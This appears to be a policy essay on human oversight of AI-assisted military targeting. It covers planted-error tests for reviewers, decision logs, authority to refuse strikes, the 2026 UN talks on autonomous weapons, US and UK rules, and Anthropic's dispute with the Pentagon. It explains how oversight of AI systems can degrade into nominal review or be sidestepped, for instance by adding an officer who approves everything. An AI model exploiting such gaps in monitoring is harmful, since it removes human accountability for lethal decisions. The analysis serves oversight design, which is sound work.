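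For some tasks, nobody knows how reliable a system is. The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* points out that the usual grounds for trust, such as good data and careful validation, help least when the output is about the future. An army can check a model's 80% confidence that an object is a truck against a thousand known trucks, but it can't check an 80% confidence that an enemy brigade will retreat if it loses a bridge, because that battle will happen only once. Müller and colleagues note a similar problem with advice on going to war, since nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise. In such cases, an honest display would state that the system has no track record instead of giving a percentage.

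### Planted errors and practice without the machine

Planted errors are meant to catch reviewers who have stopped checking, which Johnson's override count can't do on its own. The laboratory studies are a kind of planted-error test, so there is good evidence that planted errors can measure overreliance. It is less certain that they prevent it, but people watch a machine more closely when its accuracy varies, which suggests an occasional false entry would keep reviewers alert.

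The test needs many planted errors, however. A team that normally catches 80% of errors would usually catch between 13 and 19 out of 20, with the variation due to chance. A test with 20 planted errors would therefore expose a team that had stopped looking, but not one that had become slightly careless. The errors should also include missing warnings, like the one reported at Minab, and the system would need a lock to stop any planted target from leading to a real strike.

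Planted errors could make people too suspicious. Kahn and colleagues conclude that teaching people to resist wrong advice doesn't automatically make them better at accepting correct advice. A fair test would also include targets that staff had confirmed by other means, and count how many of these the reviewers wrongly rejected.

Training without the machine is meant to prevent moral deskilling and prepare soldiers for when the connection fails. Dobos and colleagues add that soldiers who lose the habit of moral judgement would also lack it as civilians. The evidence that such training works is indirect, since no study has followed officers for long enough. The Australian trainees had done shooting exercises before, and almost half had taken a course in military ethics, yet many still misjudged the man with the camera. Practice alone may therefore not be enough, so exercises without the machine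 need someone to tell trainees afterwards what they missed.

Officers also need practice with a machine that is going wrong. The legal magazine JUSTICE recommends simulations that teach commanders to recognise when a system is behaving strangely. It says that the Israeli military has written procedures with safeguards that encourage officers to use the systems critically. Given the accounts of cursory checking in Gaza, the fact that those procedures exist is weak evidence that officers followed them.

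### Authority to refuse, and records

A reviewer who spots a mistake still has to be able to stop the strike. The pressure to let it go ahead probably grows as a war goes on. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that after about two weeks a force is working through the last of its prepared targets, and commanders start demanding new ones. An officer who rejects a third of the targets at that point will be unpopular with those commanders.

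None of the experiments gave participants a commander demanding targets, so they did not test whether people refuse under such pressure. The case of the Ukrainian pilot Havinskyi shows that moral conviction isn't always enough. An army could let any reviewer pause a strike without a full justification, and let only a named superior overrule the pause, giving written reasons. Johnson's log of dissent would then show how often this happened and whether the objectors suffered for it. The weak point is that the same superiors usually write the objectors' performance reports.

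Someone should also be entitled to refuse a lawful strike. According to a War on the Rocks article, British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether the force could strike lawfully and a policy adviser consider whether it should. Its hypothetical example is an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also in secret ceasefire talks. Killing him would almost certainly end the talks, but he is about to leave for an unknown destination. A confidence score cannot determine whether the force should strike him.

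Records are meant to help people learn from mistakes and hold those responsible to account. Filler argues that AI can improve on human memory, because software can store the information a commander considered and the options they rejected. After the mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, investigators reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. War on the Rocks warns that they couldn't have done this if a system had nominated the target in a way nobody could trace, and JUSTICE has the same concern about investigations of possible war crimes.

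Even a complete log can't show whether an officer looked at a picture, only that it was open for 40 seconds. The most valuable entry may be the reviewer's first judgement, saved before the machine's answer appears, because investigators can use it to see whether the machine changed the reviewer's mind. The army could also use these entries to measure how often the machine changes reviewers' judgements for better or worse.

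### Whether oversight can survive machine speed

All this takes time, and critics can reasonably ask whether an army could spare it against an enemy that skips these steps. War on the Rocks accepts much of this objection. It says Western armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight and also benefit from targeting at machine speed, and cites the thousand strikes on the first day of the war with Iran.

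It proposes redesigning oversight around a limited set of judgements that allied governments agree must stay human, and using AI to support them. The software could point out relevant precedents or allies' sensitivities. Another system could act as a "red team" (a group assigned to attack its own side's plans) and challenge every recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) also rejects the idea that an advantage will come from replacing military judgement with faster computation. It calls for systems that preserve responsibility, expose uncertainty and encourage people to ask questions.

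The redesign also has problems. War on the Rocks admits that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved, and that its plan would require governments to trust the technology more than they do now. A red team would also need different sources from the targeting software, because a team using the same sources would have missed the school in Minab too.

The objection is also much stronger for some targets than others. A ship's crew has seconds to stop an incoming missile, so people have to make the decision in advance, as they do with the Goalkeeper. A mortar that is firing allows a minute or two. But a building that has stood for ten years does not itself require a decision in 86 seconds. If staff have too little time to review such targets, it is usually because somebody chose to attack so many at once. That may have military advantages, such as surprise, but a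 commander could instead limit each day's strikes on fixed targets to the number that staff can properly check.

How many strikes to carry out should be one of the few judgements left to humans. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) notes that decision-support systems let armed forces find and attack more lawful targets, and do so faster. Reviewers who assess one target at a time may correctly approve each of a thousand strikes without anyone asking whether a thousand is too many.

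## What states require and what they are negotiating

The law of war regulates each attack and places the duties on the people who plan and order it. It doesn't limit how many lawful strikes an army may carry out in a day. The law already applies to autonomous weapons, but states have argued at the United Nations for more than a decade about whether it is enough.

### What an attacker already has to do

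*Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A commander who wants to attack the bus has three main duties. The rule of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives, and the bus is a military objective only while the army is using it. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The commander must also take precautions, which include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing a weapon that spares civilians, and calling off the attack if it becomes clear that the soldiers have got off.

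Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, also requires states to review new weapons before using them, to determine whether their use would break the law in some or all circumstances. The United States and Türkiye haven't joined the protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

Some of these duties need more human judgement than others. Software might well recognise a tank in an empty desert, but the bus would be much harder to classify because it looks the same whoever is inside. Proportionality probably needs the most judgement, since there is no common unit for comparing dead passengers with a delayed battalion. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks, British diplomats say that the protocol's rule on precautions requires judgements about the expected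 effects and advantage.

The Red Cross told the same meeting that people must be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. Singapore added that the legal test is what an attacker can expect, not perfect prediction. It also said that nobody could usefully intervene in an air-defence system that has seconds to fire.

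The duty to call off an attack is the weak point. It applies when it "becomes apparent" that the target is the wrong one, but nobody can see this if the drone is flying in radio silence. An army could therefore seem to comply by not looking. The duty to choose weapons carefully partly closes this loophole, because a commander who could have sent a drone with a working link needs a good reason to send one without, though enemy jamming will often provide one.

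### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that all the others support.

A group of government experts met formally for 30 days over three years to draft "elements" of a possible agreement. It adopted them by consensus at a session that began on 4 September 2026 and ended early the next day. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding.

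Much of the argument concerned word order. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The agreed elements refer to "control and human judgment". Israel had objected that the older phrase could suggest a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In the new order, "human" describes only the judgement, so some of the control can come from the weapon's design or limits on its mission. Britain supported the change because it considers human mechanisms only one part of control.

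Greece accepted the new order because the draft made clear that humans exercise the control. But the draft allows them to do so "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh feared that this would let human involvement become merely remote or procedural, according to the United Nations transcript. The fear seems reasonable, because in the hypothetical farm case the headquarters that wrote the 12-hour rule could say that it had controlled the drone indirectly, even though the family died.

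Türkiye went further in a statement just before the final session, according to another United Nations transcript. It said that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing law and don't require constant direct control. This is only one state's reading, but nobody has to settle which reading is right because the elements are not binding.

In the same transcript, the group's chair explained that whether the draft definition covered a weapon depended on what it can do, not on what its makers designed it for. A weapon counts as autonomous if soldiers choose a category of target and the weapon decides which members of it to attack, but not if soldiers themselves choose a particular group of targets, such as one enemy formation. On this reading, the definition would exclude a drone that can only finish an attack on the truck its pilot selected, but would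 include the quadcopters reportedly used near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia is harder to classify, because people chose the target if it was the petrol station, but the software chose it if the station was only where the drone was to look for a target.

The experts reached consensus partly by cutting the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to ethics, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The chair had already dropped a paragraph about making or acquiring weapons that can't comply with the law. According to a United Nations transcript from 3 September, some states rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the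 chair thought "should" might weaken existing duties.

Losing traceability could matter a great deal to investigators after a wrongful strike. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the chair did keep a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. A summary from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, concludes that the report does little more than repeat existing law. That seems right about human control, but the shared definition is new. The American delegation said the group had long been unable to agree on one.

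### Why there is still no treaty

The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

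Russia also objected to the agenda on the first day and wanted the European Union and other observers to speak only in one session at the end of the week, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). Shortly after 4 a.m. on the last day, the conference's president announced a compromise. The experts will develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. States have moved from discussing whether to write rules to drafting them, but they haven't agreed to ban any weapons.

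*Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026) sets out three American arguments against new binding rules: existing law already requires human judgement where it matters most, fixed standards would handicap American forces against enemies who ignore them, and commanders and operators remain accountable anyway. In March 2026 the US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It argues that no single threshold suits every weapon. A ship's defence against drones, for example, may need less human input at the moment of firing than a munition searching for targets in a city. This is a good argument against a single threshold, but it does not rule out stricter rules for weapons used in cities.

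Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, China supports a binding treaty, but only "when conditions are ripe". This commits China to very little until states agree on definitions and scope.

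Supporters of a treaty think they have talked long enough. Austria said in September that another mandate merely to deliberate wouldn't resolve the outstanding issues. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, argues that one year of negotiations would be enough and that a treaty must ban weapons that target people.

The Red Cross also wants that ban. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons wouldn't seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The bus would be off limits, and so would a petrol station in a city. A weapon could destroy a tank with three people inside but couldn't attack one soldier standing beside it. This distinction makes more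 sense as a practical response to how hard it is for software to recognise surrender than as a way to protect the enemy's dignity.

Supporters may not need consensus to begin negotiations. According to Stop Killer Robots, Article 8 of the convention requires a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties, at least 65, agree to a proposal for one. Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties in favour of negotiations in September, though some might not want to start without the major powers. A treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The United States, Russia and China, for example, have never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which states negotiated outside the convention.

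### What American and British rules add

While the talks continue, each state also sets rules for its own forces. The American rules rest on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", realistic testing and legal review. Senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. In May 2026 the Lieber Institute article still treated the 2023 version as the foundation of American policy. The more notable change that year came in April, when the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine.

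According to the article, the directive means in practice that people must be able to understand, intervene in and override a weapon when necessary. The word "appropriate" doesn't guarantee that, and nobody can override a drone after losing contact with it. The article also warns that a flexible standard can become nominal oversight when software produces large numbers of targets. Its evidence includes reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza, but Kahn and colleagues doubt those reports.

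British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be live supervision or setting the weapon's limits beforehand. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence added a directive, JSP 936, that covers AI throughout defence, including software that only gives advice. At the UN in September 2026, British diplomats said it was critical to keep the human judgement needed to apply the law and warned against focusing on one person at one moment.

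Suppose an officer sends a drone to look for tanks in a two-kilometre square for 20 minutes. The table lists the main demands on the people responsible.

| Rules | Status | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Binding | Judge that the attack is lawful, take feasible precautions, and call it off if it becomes clear that it isn't |
| UN elements of 2026 | Not binding | Exercise control and judgement, directly or indirectly, so that the attack complies with the law |
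| US directive | Binding within the Pentagon, which can change it | Exercise "appropriate" judgement, and use a weapon that has passed testing and legal review |
| UK policy | Government policy, which ministers can change | Supervise the drone or set its limits beforehand, as the context requires |
| Red Cross proposal | Not adopted | Send it only against objects that are military by nature, limit its area and time, and have a way to deactivate it |

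None of these rules, not even the Red Cross proposal, requires the officer to approve each tank. The diplomats are mostly arguing about how tightly people must limit a weapon before they let it choose targets. In public debate, people often assume that the choice is between a human in the loop and no human control.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, so a supplier might want firmer limits in its contract. Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused, insisted on access for "any lawful use", and then designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that, according to the Lieber Institute article, referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

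The courts have so far split over two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company requested the rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

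These cases are about how the government may treat a supplier, and they won't decide whether autonomous weapons are lawful. The government's worry about depending on a supplier has some merit, whatever one thinks of Anthropic's limits. The Ukrainian officer who feared that SpaceX might switch off Starlink had much the same worry. But "any lawful use" protects the public less than it may seem to, because the law doesn't require a person to approve each attack and the Pentagon decides what counts as appropriate judgement.

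Anthropic's limit on weapons was narrow too. It wouldn't have ruled out Maven's use of Claude in the Iran campaign, because people still approved the strikes.

### What the rules leave out

The UN elements would apply to a drone that searches an area, chooses a warehouse and attacks it. They wouldn't apply if software chose the same warehouse, an officer approved the choice after a quick glance, and somebody then fired a missile at the coordinates, because neither the software nor the missile both selects and attacks the target. If a future treaty keeps this definition, an army could avoid the treaty's limits by adding an officer who approves everything.

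The attack on the school in Minab was of the second kind. The ordinary law of war already required the strike's planners to do everything feasible to verify what the building was, and rules written for autonomous weapons would have added nothing.

Legal reviews might cover some of the software that nominates targets, because the 1977 protocol requires states to review new "means or methods" of warfare as well as weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws on experience with cyber weapons to suggest which AI tools deserve a review, and when a tool that keeps learning needs another. When to repeat a review is an urgent question for targeting software, because its makers may update it during a war. The UN experts didn't settle that question even for weapons, and the United States and France listed the review of modified systems among the issues that need more work.

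Cyber and influence missions fit the rules even less well. The main duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to "attacks", which the protocol defines as acts of violence. A cyber operation that makes two trains collide would surely count. States disagree about one that only disables the signals, and a campaign of forged messages would rarely count. The protocol also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. That duty could arguably cover the analyst who marks a farmhouse on a map long before anyone plans to bomb it, but it is too vague for the analyst to know what to check.

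*Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* reports that 54 states have endorsed a non-binding, American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which isn't limited to weapons. The experts' mandate for 2027 and 2028 allows for "other possible measures", but its subject is still autonomous weapons, so states that want rules for targeting software will probably have to negotiate them elsewhere.
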